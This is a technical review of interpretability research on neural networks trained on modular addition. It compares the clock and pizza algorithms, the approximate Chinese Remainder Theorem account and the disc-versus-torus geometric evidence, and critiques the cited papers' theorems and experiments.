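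The early equations for quadratic networks do not predict accompanying pizzas, because each frequency grows independently of its double. A changing error may explain them. When the phases match, learning a main circle leaves an error in the waves 2a−c and 2b−c. A neuron that takes in the doubled frequency and outputs the main one can reduce that error, so its utility rises once the main circle exists. This explanation extends the reasoning of *Alternating Gradient Flows* to a case its theorem does not cover. The pizzas' later weakening would fit the stage in which weight decay removes each neuron's weaker frequencies.

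### The near-uniform-start hypothesis

A possible reason the pizza pattern fades is that learned attention starts out nearly uniform, so a transformer with ordinary attention begins training close to the constant-attention architecture.

The starting weights make it plausible that a transformer can learn the pizza algorithm before attention contributes much. Suppose a transformer of width 128 has heads of 32 dimensions, and all its weights, including the position vectors, start as random numbers with variance 1/128. By direct calculation, the difference s between the two tokens' scores is then typically about 0.02. The gate tanh(s/2), which controls how much multiplication attention does, is therefore about 0.01, and each token gets within about one percentage point of half the attention weight.

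The hypothesis also fits the direction of the trends in the phase diagram. At attention rate α, the gradient reaching the attention scores is proportional to α, so a low rate should keep attention near uniform for longer and give the pizza algorithm more time to develop. Wider networks may fit the data sooner through their neurons, which would leave less error to push attention away from uniform. That could explain why the boundary moves to higher attention rates as width increases.

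A serious difficulty with this hypothesis is that AdamW rescales each weight's steps, so a weak training signal does not necessarily mean slow change. At Zhong's learning rate of 0.001, a weight of typical starting size can change by its own size in about 90 steps. Uniform attention might therefore last only a small part of training. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the pizza algorithm later faded in some networks but survived in the wide one with ordinary attention.

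An experiment could separate the early pattern from the final choice. It would train many networks near the boundary between clock and pizza, using the same set of random starting weights under three conditions:

- ordinary starting weights
- query and key weights (the matrices that produce the scores) ten times larger at the start, which would raise the typical score difference to about 2.2 and the gate to about 0.8
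- attention held uniform for a chosen number of steps and then released

Throughout training, the experimenters would record the size of the gates, how the correct logits depend on a−b, and the phases and product terms in the pre-activations. If the hypothesis is right, the pizza pattern should be weak or absent in networks that start with open gates, and should fade in the others only after their gates open. If the pattern is just as strong with open gates, the hypothesis is wrong.

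The third condition tests whether the early stage affects the final algorithm. If holding attention uniform for longer makes more networks end up with the pizza algorithm, a theory has to model the course of training. If the share stays the same, the near-uniform start explains only a temporary pattern, and the final algorithm depends on the later balance between the loss and weight decay. The recorded phases and product terms would also show whether networks that move away from the pizza algorithm start multiplying in attention or give their neurons different phases for a and b.

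## The proposal that every network approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem

Theories of margins, symmetry and training explain features that the clock and the pizza share, but they do not predict which one a transformer will learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), treats the clock and the pizza as two ways of implementing a single strategy. The paper models this strategy on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The clock and pizza formulas each describe one frequency, whereas the strategy describes how several frequencies combine to identify an answer.

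### Splitting one sum into smaller sums

Suppose a modulus n is a product of factors that have no common divisor, such as 15 = 3 · 5. The theorem states that the remainders on division by 3 and by 5 together determine a number modulo 15. To add 4 and 9 modulo 15, one can therefore add them modulo 3, which gives 1 + 0 = 1, and modulo 5, which gives 4 + 4 = 8, or 3. The numbers from 0 to 14 with remainder 1 modulo 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. Those with remainder 3 modulo 5 are 3, 8 and 13. Only 13 is in both lists, so 13 is the answer. (The paper's own example, for 91 = 7 · 13, misprints the 13 as 3 in the main text, but an appendix has it right.)

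Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. Waves can pick out cosets when the frequency divides the modulus. For n = 15, the wave cos(2π · 5a/15) equals cos(2πa/3), so it depends only on the remainder of a modulo 3. A network with neurons at frequencies 3 and 5 could apply the theorem exactly, using negative constants to keep each neuron inactive unless the answer lies in its coset.

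A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, and no wave for such a modulus takes the same value on a whole coset. Yet networks learn much the same waves for prime and composite moduli, so McCracken's group looked for a looser definition of a coset.

### Approximate cosets modulo 59

One of the frequencies in Model A, Zhong's main constant-attention network, is 15. Its step size is 4, because 15 · 4 = 60 leaves remainder 1 modulo 59. Adding 4 to a number therefore moves it 60/59 of a turn around the circle, which is one full turn and one extra place. The order around the circle is 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 56, followed by 1, 5, 9 and so on.

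An approximate coset is a run of consecutive numbers in this order, such as 51, 55, 0, 4, 8. A neuron whose wave peaks at 0 has almost the same value for these five numbers (0.977, 0.994, 1, 0.994 and 0.977). The number 1 is 15 places from 0 on the circle and has a value of −0.03. The number 2 is nearly opposite 0 and has a value of −0.999. The neuron therefore responds roughly to the remainder modulo 4.

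The forum post *interpreting modular addition in mlps* gives the same intuition, using the example of a neuron that fires strongly when a is close to 1 modulo 5 and b is close to 2 modulo 5, and that then favours answers close to 3 modulo 5. Modulo 59, a neuron of frequency 12 behaves like this because 12 · 5 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59.

To compare neurons of different frequencies, McCracken's group renames the numbers. For frequency 15, each number a gets the new name 15a modulo 59, which is its place on the circle. The wave then has frequency 1. Renaming preserves addition. For example, 20 + 41 is 2 modulo 59. The new names of 20 and 41 are 5 and 25, which add up to 30, and 30 is the new name of 2. (The paper's formal definition applies the step size the wrong way round. As printed, it would turn frequency 15 into frequency 11, not frequency 1.)

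After this remapping, single neurons from a fully connected network, Model A, and Zhong's clock network traced nearly the same curve. The comparison held b at 5 and varied only a, so it shows that each neuron has one wave in a, but not how the phases for a and b are related. That relation distinguishes the pizza output from the clock output.

### Adding the votes

The strategy, which the paper calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, has three steps:

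- Choose random frequencies, with a number of them of the order of log n.
- For each frequency, make neurons that prefer different approximate cosets, so that together they favour answers close to the correct one on that circle.
- Add the votes of all the neurons to each candidate answer.

Suppose the correct answer modulo 59 is 22. The table uses Model A's three frequencies, with 15 in place of its mirror image 44. The last column gives the score of the wrong answer 42 under the clock formula.

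| Frequency | Step size | Answers within two steps of 22 | Score of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 41, 2, 22, 42, 3 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 4 | 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 | 0.862 |
| 17 | 7 | 8, 15, 22, 29, 36 | 0.080 |

No two of these sets share any number except 22. The answer 42 is a neighbour of 22 at frequency 3 but 14 steps away at frequency 17. Its total of 1.94 is one of the two highest among the wrong answers, but well below 22's total of 3.

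Individual neurons narrow down the answer much less than these short lists suggest. Direct calculation shows that a simple neuron (one that receives a wave in a plus a wave in b) with ReLU and no added constant fires on about half of all input pairs. It raises the correct answer's logit in only about half of those cases. It still helps because its output is on average 2.4 times as strong when it raises that logit as when it lowers it. These neurons add weak evidence that becomes reliable only when many are combined, rather than eliminating candidates as the exact theorem does.

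One of the paper's theorems states that first-layer simple neurons fire on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. This constraint is weak because the definition of an approximate coset allows a run long enough to include every number. The paper acknowledges that all sinusoidal neurons satisfy the theorem, so the question for experiments is whether trained neurons are sinusoidal.

### How many frequencies are enough

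Theorem 4.7 gives the number of frequencies needed for a chosen margin. It models the logit for candidate c as a sum of m clock outputs of equal strength,

h(c) = cos(2πf₁(c−a−b)/n) + … + cos(2πf_m(c−a−b)/n),

with each frequency drawn at random. The correct answer scores m. The theorem states that, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores at least δm less if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2−2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

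The parameters ρ and δ lie between 0 and 1. For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, the condition simplifies to m > ln n. For n = 59, ln n is 4.08, so five frequencies are enough for a gap of about 0.78 with probability at least one half.

The proof is partly heuristic. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which the paper says is a poor approximation away from x = 0. This overstates the gap, since 1 − cos x is never larger than x²/2. Other steps err in the opposite direction, and the conclusion seems to hold for n = 59, where direct calculation gives five random frequencies a more than 90% chance of reaching the gap.

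A good margin requires the logarithmic number of frequencies, but a correct answer can require fewer. Wang and colleagues' proof that independent random phases are enough for a wide ReLU network holds for any list of nonzero frequencies, even if all the neurons share one. McCracken's group found networks that used a single frequency, but they were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings.

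The number of frequencies also only loosely resembles the number of factors the exact theorem would use. The paper compares this number, which grows logarithmically with n, to the number of factors of n, and notes that 2^i has i factors. But the Chinese Remainder Theorem requires coprime factors, so it cannot split a power of 2. It would split 91 into 7 and 13 and leave the prime 89 whole, yet the paper reports about 4.5 frequencies for both.

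### Why pizza votes are different

Theorem 4.7 assumes clock outputs, in which every frequency contributes with the same strength for every input pair. A pizza network weights the contribution of frequency f by |cos(πf(a−b)/n)|, so the number of useful contributions depends on the inputs. With Model A's three frequencies, the gap must be at least 0.47 when δ ≈ 0.156. The idealized clock has a gap of 1.06, but the idealized pizza's gap is only 0.07 for some pairs.

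A similar theorem probably holds for pizza outputs, but it would require more frequencies. The gap must be large for every combination of a wrong answer and a difference a−b, so there are roughly n² conditions instead of n. Because the chance of failing any one condition falls exponentially as m grows, the required number of frequencies still grows like log n, but the constant at least doubles. The gaps are also smaller. When a and b differ, the hardest wrong answers are 2a and 2b, where direct calculation for p = 59 gives an average gap of 0.43 per frequency, compared with about 1 for the clock.

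The paper supports the clock assumption with one network, in which shifting both a and b by 2 shifted the contributions of each frequency by about 4. A pizza output would also pass this test, because it keeps its form when both inputs shift by the same amount. A better test would shift a and b by different amounts. In their later paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that the neurons of both kinds of transformer respond most strongly when a is close to b, and infer that the logits depend on a−b, which conflicts with the assumption behind Theorem 4.7.

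The random draw of frequencies is closer to what networks do. Over 100,000 random starts of fully connected networks for n = 89 and n = 91, each frequency appeared about equally often. But the draws within one network were not independent. Networks that learned a frequency were less likely to also learn its double or half, probably because an answer that is close at frequency f is also fairly close at 2f, so the second frequency adds little. Pizza networks do use doubled frequencies, which form their accompanying circles. However, these can be weaker components inside neurons, as in Yip's networks, and a count of each neuron's main frequency would then miss them.

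### The frequency counts

To test the logarithmic prediction, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* trained transformers for moduli from 7 to 4,013 and fully connected networks for moduli from 3 to 4,999, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fit the number of frequencies closely in every architecture. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop paper from the same group, adds that the curves for ordinary and constant attention have nearly identical constants.

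These results show that the number of frequencies grows slowly, but they are less informative about the cause because other settings changed along with the modulus. The fully connected networks had 8n neurons, and their weight-decay penalty fell ten-thousandfold from the smallest modulus to the largest. The transformers also grew wider with n, but always had four attention heads. In a separate experiment, McCracken's group found that wider networks learn fewer frequencies, though it does not fully understand why. The number of frequencies could therefore grow differently if the width were fixed.

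The paper also labels transformers by architecture, calling every one with ordinary attention a clock and every one with constant attention a pizza. But Zhong and colleagues found a transformer of width 1,024 that learned the pizza algorithm with ordinary attention, and their results shifted towards the pizza as networks widened. Some of the large networks labelled as clocks may therefore have had pizza outputs. The nearly identical constants come from a comparison of two architectures, and would be unsurprising if those architectures often produced similar outputs.

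The cleanest experiment compared networks with 1,024 neurons, the same learning rate and the same penalty. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and further layers reduced it again under almost all training settings. The first result agrees with *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, where two-layer networks without an embedding spread their neurons evenly over all frequencies.

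McCracken's group says it does not know why networks use only a few frequencies. Theorem 4.7 shows that a few are enough for a reasonable margin, but in the simplified network of Morwani and colleagues, using all of them gives the widest margin. The theorem therefore does not explain why a network would stop at a few.

Weight decay may be part of the reason, because dividing the weight among many frequencies reduces the margin more with each matrix that a signal passes through. For idealized clock outputs modulo 59, direct calculation shows that using only the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 gives 35% of the full set's margin when there are two matrices, 108% when there are three and about 340% when there are four. An embedding and a hidden layer each add a matrix, so this would explain both reductions. The calculation ignores attention and treats the ReLU layers as passing each frequency on unchanged,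 and nobody has tested the explanation.

Factors other than the modulus and architecture must also affect how many frequencies a network uses. When Sager and colleagues equalized the learning signals across neurons without changing either, the network still relied on a small set of the 15 frequencies modulo 31 but spread its dependence over more of them.

### Replacing neurons with fitted waves

The proposal requires first-layer neurons to be simple. McCracken's group tested this on addition modulo 59 by training 500 networks for each combination of architecture and width, with widths from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. A single frequency described most pre-activations well. Secondary frequencies were more common in narrower networks and faded as width increased.

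The group also replaced the neurons' pre-activations with fitted waves and measured accuracy again. It trained ten networks at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten kept perfect accuracy after the replacement. In fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers, most combinations succeeded at every layer when the fit was a sum of waves in a and waves in b. The same was true for the first layer of the transformers.

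This is strong evidence that simple neurons capture what the networks need to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about which algorithm they use. Clock and pizza outputs both give perfect accuracy, so a replacement could change how the logits depend on a−b without causing any errors. Comparing the logits before and after replacement would show whether it does.

Later transformer layers also needed a second-order wave in a+b. In the second layer of two-layer transformers, some neurons were simple, some carried waves in a+b and others mixed the two. Under some training settings, nearly all remained simple. The workshop paper interprets this as pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. But any network that adds correctly must eventually form a wave in a+b, and a ReLU layer can form one from simple neurons, so finding these waves in a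 second layer does not show that attention performed a multiplication.

Deeper networks also reached a lower loss with fewer frequencies. The paper suggests, without proof, that later layers repeat the first layer's computation and so correct its errors, much as an error-correcting code uses redundancy.

The sinusoidal description has exceptions. About a quarter of the fully connected networks modulo 91 contained "fine-tuning" neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency. Deleting these neurons hardly affected accuracy in the network the group examined. The near-square waves in Swaroop's networks are another exception. Swaroop proved that idealized networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as they widen. A square wave is constant over a run of neighbouring numbers, so it fits the idea of an approximate coset even better than a cosine does. The approximate-coset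 description therefore still applies to these networks, although the exact formula for a simple neuron does not.

The group also claims to explain the non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. In one network modulo 91, plotting two principal components of the same frequency gave a circle, while plotting two of different frequencies gave a tangled curve. The difference in frequency accounts for the shapes, but probably not for the two thirds of one-layer runs that failed Zhong's circularity test. That test examines each component separately, so two pure waves of different frequencies would pass it.

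### The case for the abstract level

McCracken's group compares its template to breadth-first search, a strategy for exploring a network of connected points that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, Nanda's and Zhong's groups described the circuit for one frequency, and the whole network's algorithm lies in how the frequencies combine. The distinction is useful because it yields predictions about frequency counts, depth and composite moduli that the formulas for a single circle do not.

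The proposal also connects addition to a very different task, composing permutations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied fully connected networks that compose permutations of five or six objects. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that such networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated that set-up and reached a different conclusion, having found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

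The simplest circuit tracks whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. One neuron fires only when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd, which makes the product odd. Other neurons test statements such as "the product sends 1 to 5". The contributions from the two permutations cancel exactly when the statement is true, so if the neuron fires, the statement is false. A second neuron with the opposite signs covers cases where the first neuron's sum is negative. For five objects, 25 such statements are enough to identify any permutation.

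Since approximate cosets include exact ones, McCracken's group conjectures that all networks trained on group multiplication use exact or approximate cosets. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026), reports coset circuits in networks that add lists of numbers modulo p entry by entry. These groups have exact cosets, so the result extends the evidence to more groups but does not test the claim about approximate cosets. The evidence from permutation groups is also less settled than the conjecture suggests, because Wu's group later failed to derive a useful accuracy guarantee from the coset account.

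It is also unclear what would count against the template. Networks trained on addition modulo 91 showed no preference for frequencies with exact cosets, which the paper takes as evidence that prime and composite moduli lead to the same approximate solution. All the architectures did prefer such frequencies modulo 66, which the paper calls strong evidence that networks try to behave like the exact theorem. The template is compatible with both findings because it allows both exact and approximate cosets, but it did not predict which moduli would show the preference.

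This breadth also limits how well the template can predict whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. The template requires each frequency to favour answers near the correct one, but how strongly it does so may or may not depend on a−b. Changing the attention rate can therefore move a network from one output to the other while it still fits the template. The 2025 paper acknowledges that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features. The workshop paper claims that the two are not distinct, citing both this shared algorithm and the geometry of the networks' representations. The shared algorithm alone cannot establish that, because both outputs fit it.

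## The proposal that clock and pizza share one geometry

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fully develop the workshop paper's other argument for a single mechanism, which is geometric. They compare networks by the shapes that the neurons' pre-activations form. They conclude that transformers with constant and ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, and that the clock does not occur naturally. There is good evidence that the two architectures have similar first layers. The claim about the clock is weaker, because the theorem behind it assumes that attention does not multiply.

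The group wants to defend the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Zhong's results looked like a counterexample on a very simple task. If small networks learn unrelated circuits for addition, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and researchers would be unlikely to find common patterns.

### Discs and tori

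The method first groups all the neurons that share a main frequency. Each input pair gives one pre-activation per neuron in the group, and these values are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. For p = 59, the 59² input pairs form a cloud of 3,481 points.

Theorem 4.1 describes the cloud when every neuron is simple. With phase φ for a and phase ψ for b, a simple neuron's pre-activation expands to

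cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+ψ) = cos φ · cos wa − sin φ · sin wa + cos ψ · cos wb − sin ψ · sin wb.

Every neuron is therefore a weighted sum of the same four coordinates, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. In these coordinates, the pairs (a, b) lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. If the phases are independent, the neurons vary in all four directions, so the matrix of pre-activations has rank 4 and the torus is preserved.

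If φ = ψ in every neuron, the formula becomes

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb).

Two coordinates are now enough, so the rank is 2. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, and the cloud is the disc on which the pizza algorithm works.

Adding the torus's first coordinate to its third, and its second to its fourth, gives the disc, so the disc is a projection of the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this relationship as what the architectures have in common, and suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it.

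This unifies the two algorithms only weakly. The four coordinates are the embeddings of a and b side by side, so any first layer that only adds waves in a to waves in b, at one frequency, produces a projection of the torus. Projecting onto the disc also loses information, because pairs that are separate on the torus end up close together near the disc's centre when the embeddings of a and b are nearly opposite, whatever their sums.

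The theorem's conditions contain two small errors, both easy to repair. They require the pairs of phases to spread over an area, but pairs of equal phases all lie on a line. They also allow as few as two neurons, although rank 4 takes at least four. A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only two cases, whereas trained networks can have phases that nearly match. Even the slightest random mismatch raises the rank to 4, so measuring how much of the variance lies in the first two principal components is more useful.

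Let τ = φ − ψ, and suppose the phases otherwise cover the circle evenly. By direct calculation, the first two components hold (1+R)/2 of the variance, where R is the length of the average of the points (cos τ, sin τ) over all neurons. The table compares this share with how clock-like the output would be for ReLU neurons with no added constants.

| Phase differences τ | Variance in the first two components | Output variance explained by the clock formula |
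|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 100% | 81% |
| Uniform from −20° to 20° | 99% | 82% |
| Uniform from −45° to 45° | 95% | 84% |
| Uniform from −90° to 90° | 82% | 92% |
| Uniform over the full circle | 50% | 100% |

### The released pizza and clock networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two networks that Zhong's group had released, one labelled a pizza and the other a clock (presumably Models A and B). They plotted the neurons of frequency 17 in the pizza network and frequency 21 in the clock network. In both, the first two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. A fully connected network that added its embeddings gave the same result. In one that concatenated them, the first four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected if the phases are independent.

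A share above 99% means that the typical phase difference is at most about 11 degrees, unless every neuron has the same nonzero difference, which would also give a disc. A second plot rules out that alternative. The group summed the neurons' outputs after the ReLU and found that the total was largest near a = b in the pizza, the clock and the adding network, and fell smoothly as a and b moved apart. In the concatenating network, the total was nearly even.

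In the usual description of the clock, attention delivers a point at the angle of a+b, so the pre-activations should form a circle. They formed a disc instead, though the plot covers only one frequency in each network. This is the most direct evidence against the 2023 account of where the two networks differ. Zhong and colleagues had trained both networks themselves, so differences in training cannot explain the result.

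### Phases across hundreds of networks

To see how common aligned phases are, the group trained 703 networks of each of the four architectures on addition modulo 59. (The main text can be read as 703 in total, but the appendix gives 703 of each.) For every neuron, they recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal a = b, so the spread of the peaks around it shows how far the phases differ.

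The peaks lay exactly on the diagonal in the adding networks, close to it in both kinds of transformer, and spread across the grid in the concatenating networks. The group again compared the distributions by maximum mean discrepancy, where lower values mean greater similarity. The values below come from the appendix, which covers every pair of architectures. The caption of the heat maps gives lower values between the two kinds of transformer, 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres of mass, without explaining the difference.

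| Architectures compared | Location of the peak | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

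On either set of figures, the two kinds of transformer are closest to each other. The remaining difference is statistically significant but small.

The peak locations are probably more reliable than the centres of mass. As printed, the method for computing the centre of mass weights each input pair by the absolute value of the pre-activation. For a simple neuron, the peak and the trough lie opposite each other and would cancel, leaving no meaningful centre. The actual computation may have used the activations after the ReLU, which avoids the problem.

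The group also counted how many steps each neuron lies from the diagonal. The discrepancy between constant and ordinary attention is again small, at 0.071 for the peaks and 0.052 for the centres of mass. But for the centres of mass, ordinary attention is further from the adding networks (0.752) than from the concatenating ones (0.639), which doesn't fit the paper's statement that transformers and adding networks are nearly the same. This is probably because every neuron of an adding network lies exactly on the diagonal, and the measure exaggerates small gaps between tight clusters. Phase differences in degrees would have been easier to interpret.

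Two further limits matter for the choice between clock and pizza. First, the distributions pool neurons from all the networks, so a mixture of fully aligned and poorly aligned networks could look the same as a set of networks that are all slightly misaligned. Second, the method assumes simple neurons. A neuron that responded only to a+b would be equally active along a whole line of pairs, so its recorded peak would give no information about its phases.

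As with the re-measured 2023 metrics, the training settings differed from Zhong's and also between architectures. The fully connected networks had a weight-decay penalty of 0.0001, 4 times that of the transformers with ordinary attention and 100 times that of those with constant attention. Comparisons between architectures therefore reflect differences in training as well as design.

### Similarity scores from the conference version

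Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A third-party summary of the conference version lists scores for centred kernel alignment, which measures the similarity between two clouds of points on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring rotation and overall size.

| Architecture | First layer and disc | First layer and torus | First layer and circle | Logits and circle |
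|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added embeddings | 0.998 | 0.706 | about 0 | 0.926 |
| Constant attention | 0.988 | 0.699 | about 0 | 0.940 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.974 | 0.689 | 0.012 | 0.941 |
| Concatenated embeddings | 0.707 | 0.994 | about 0 | 0.986 |

These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with each other. An ideal disc and an ideal torus score 0.707 against each other by direct calculation, so a torus score of about 0.7 is not evidence that a network has learned part of a torus.

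The scores also help explain why the transformers fall slightly short of a perfect disc. The torus scores fall below 0.707 in almost exact proportion to the disc scores, whereas misaligned phases would push them above it. The shortfall must therefore come from something that the formula for a simple neuron of that frequency leaves out. Waves in a+b seem to account for little of it, because the circle score for ordinary attention is only 0.012. Weaker waves at other frequencies, such as the doubled frequencies Yip's group found, could be a source.

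The logit results are more surprising. Both kinds of transformer score 0.94 against the circle, where an ideal clock output would score 1 and an ideal pizza output 0.81. At a single frequency, their outputs were on average about equally close to a clock's, and more even than a pure pizza's. This supports unification better than the shape of the first layer does, because it concerns the property that Zhong and colleagues used to define the pizza. It also agrees with the group's finding that the two architectures overlap heavily in distance irrelevance. It is unknown whether the same would hold under Zhong's much stronger weight decay.

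### Counting holes

For networks with up to three hidden layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used topology, which studies features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Betti numbers count these features, with one number each for separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

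A finite set of points has no loops, so the researchers used persistent homology. This method joins points that are closer than some threshold, gradually raises the threshold, and keeps the holes that last over a wide range of thresholds. They applied it to 100 networks for each architecture at each depth.

In the first layer, the adding networks and both kinds of transformer mostly produced discs, and the concatenating networks produced tori. From the second layer on, the discs remained or became circles, while the tori became circles directly. The two kinds of transformer had nearly identical counts, except that those with ordinary attention had fewer discs in the later layers.

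The counts support the claim about first layers, but they are poorly suited to comparing outputs. At one frequency, a clock output places every pair (a, b) at the same distance from the centre, which gives a thin ring. A pizza output places each pair at distance |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which ranges from 0.027 to 1 for p = 59 and gives a broad ring with a tiny hole. The outputs differ only in the width of the ring, but both rings have one loop, so they are topologically the same.

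The tiny hole is also hard to detect. The group found some apparent discs among the logits, checked a number of them by hand, and concluded that the software had missed a small hole in each. This correction is reasonable for counting holes. But the size of each hole would have been worth recording, because those apparent discs may be the most pizza-like outputs in the sample.

### Does the clock occur?

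The paper states that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Its theorem cannot establish this, because it assumes that all neurons are simple. That assumption already excludes the clock, since no weighted sum of simple neurons' pre-activations is a wave in a+b. The claim therefore rests on the evidence that first-layer neurons are simple. This evidence comes mainly from the fits by McCracken's group, and those fits did not test how the logits depend on a−b.

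The paper's appendix reports exceptions. In transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons combine the usual sum with a second-order term, a wave in a+b at the same frequency. (The printed formula for this term also contains c, which cannot be right because a pre-activation does not depend on the candidate answer.) These neurons left faint off-diagonal patches in the plot of summed activations, which appeared only with ordinary attention. The group concludes that attention is too weakly nonlinear for all the neurons of a frequency to learn the second-order wave.

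Attention does multiply in some of these networks. The explanation that it is too weak to do more is plausible but untested. The architecture allows much stronger multiplication than the group observed, since two heads can together pass on a pure product. The limit may come from the solutions that training finds under particular settings.

Even if attention multiplies strongly, a perfect circle should not appear in this layer, because attention cannot double an angle when a = b. For equal inputs, the pre-activations are a linear function of a single embedding (ignoring position). If the embedding contains only frequency k, they follow a wave in wa, whereas a circle for the sum requires a wave in 2wa. Pairs with a = b must therefore lie on the rim of the disc, unless the embedding also contains frequency 2k.

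Multiplication would show up at the centre of the disc, where the plain sum of opposite points vanishes and the gated difference that attention can add is strongest. A network could have a first layer that looks like a disc over most of its area and still use attention to separate the pairs near the centre.

The findings thus refute a literal reading of the clock, in which attention alone produces the summed angle and passes it to the neurons. Attention may still contribute to the output, and some networks may still have a clock output. The concatenating networks, which have no attention, come close to a clock output.

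### How a clock network can have a disc

If the released clock is Model B, its disc is hard to reconcile with its logits. On a perfect disc, pairs whose two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle have almost the same pre-activations, even when their sums differ, and no later step can separate them at that frequency. Yet in Model B, a−b accounts for at most 28% of the variance of the correct logits. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, its accuracy did not vary with a−b.

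Doubled frequencies can make an intact network's output more even, as they did for Yip's group, but isolating one circle removes the others, including any at a doubled frequency. Frequency 21 may behave differently from the circles that Zhong's group isolated, since a network may treat its frequencies differently. But it would have to be a minor frequency, because Model B reached full accuracy with its first three circles alone, and none of them looked like a pizza.

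The missing information could also lie in the last 1% of the variance. Suppose a wave in a+b, with the most helpful phase, makes up 1% of each pre-activation's variance. By direct calculation, nearly opposite pairs then get about 14% of the signal that equal pairs get, compared with 3% for a pure pizza. The clock formula would explain about 87% of the output's variance, up from 81%. This second-order term would be too small to notice in a plot of two components. It would clearly strengthen the signal for the weakest pairs, but it would not by itself turn a pizza into a clock.

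Products could also bypass the neurons through a skip connection, which carries the result of attention directly to the logits. A product that the neurons' input weights ignore would not appear in the pre-activations. Nanda's group removed the skip connection from its own network without losing accuracy, but measuring accuracy would not have detected a change in how the logits depend on a−b.

Since both networks are public, a direct test would be easy to run. It would replace the clock network's pre-activations with their projection onto the disc, frequency by frequency, and measure how strongly the correct logits then depend on a−b. A separate run would remove the skip connection instead. If the projection made the network behave like a pizza network, the small remainder outside the disc would explain why it is a clock. If only removing the skip connection had that effect, the explanation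 would lie in that connection rather than in the neurons.

### Evidence from a different task

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) provide independent evidence in *Assign and Add* that ordinary attention can end up simply adding. They trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which either number could be a variable, as in "b = 17, b + 19". The network had one attention head per layer and 512 neurons, all in the second layer.

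The neurons received a vector almost exactly parallel to the sum of the two numbers' transformed embeddings. When Exoo and colleagues fed the neurons that sum instead, the network answered 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs correctly, missing about two. One neuron that they plotted in full closely matched the formula for a simple neuron of frequency 11.

Both numbers pass through the same embedding table and the same head, so a plain sum forces the phases to match. This network therefore has a disc in the layer that does the addition, although the paper does not discuss clocks and pizzas or report how the logits vary with a−b. The mathematical model in the paper's appendix uses quadratic neurons and has extra peaks at 2a and 2b, which are characteristic of a quadratic pizza output.

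The case is informative but special. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, and attention in this network is also used to find the numbers assigned to the variables. In addition, a single head cannot treat the two numbers separately, whereas several heads could.

Other authors have not settled on a view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites the clock and the pizza as proof that one task has several algorithmic solutions, but also mentions the account that unifies the known addition algorithms through an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In October 2026, Riemenschneider and Frank still used the clock as the standard description. No direct reply to the geometric argument appears to have been published.

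### How far phases align

The geometric work describes a network by two measurable quantities, the spread of the phase differences τ and the strength of any second-order term, instead of classifying it as clock or pizza. The phase differences are zero by design when a network adds embeddings from a shared table, but they are spread out after training when it concatenates them.

Ordinary attention still needs a theory. Its heads could leave the phases as free as concatenation does, yet the phases in most neurons stay close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to an architectural bias towards the diagonal, but that only describes the pattern. Two possible causes are that attention starts out nearly uniform and that a network needs less weight when it places both numbers' circles in one plane.

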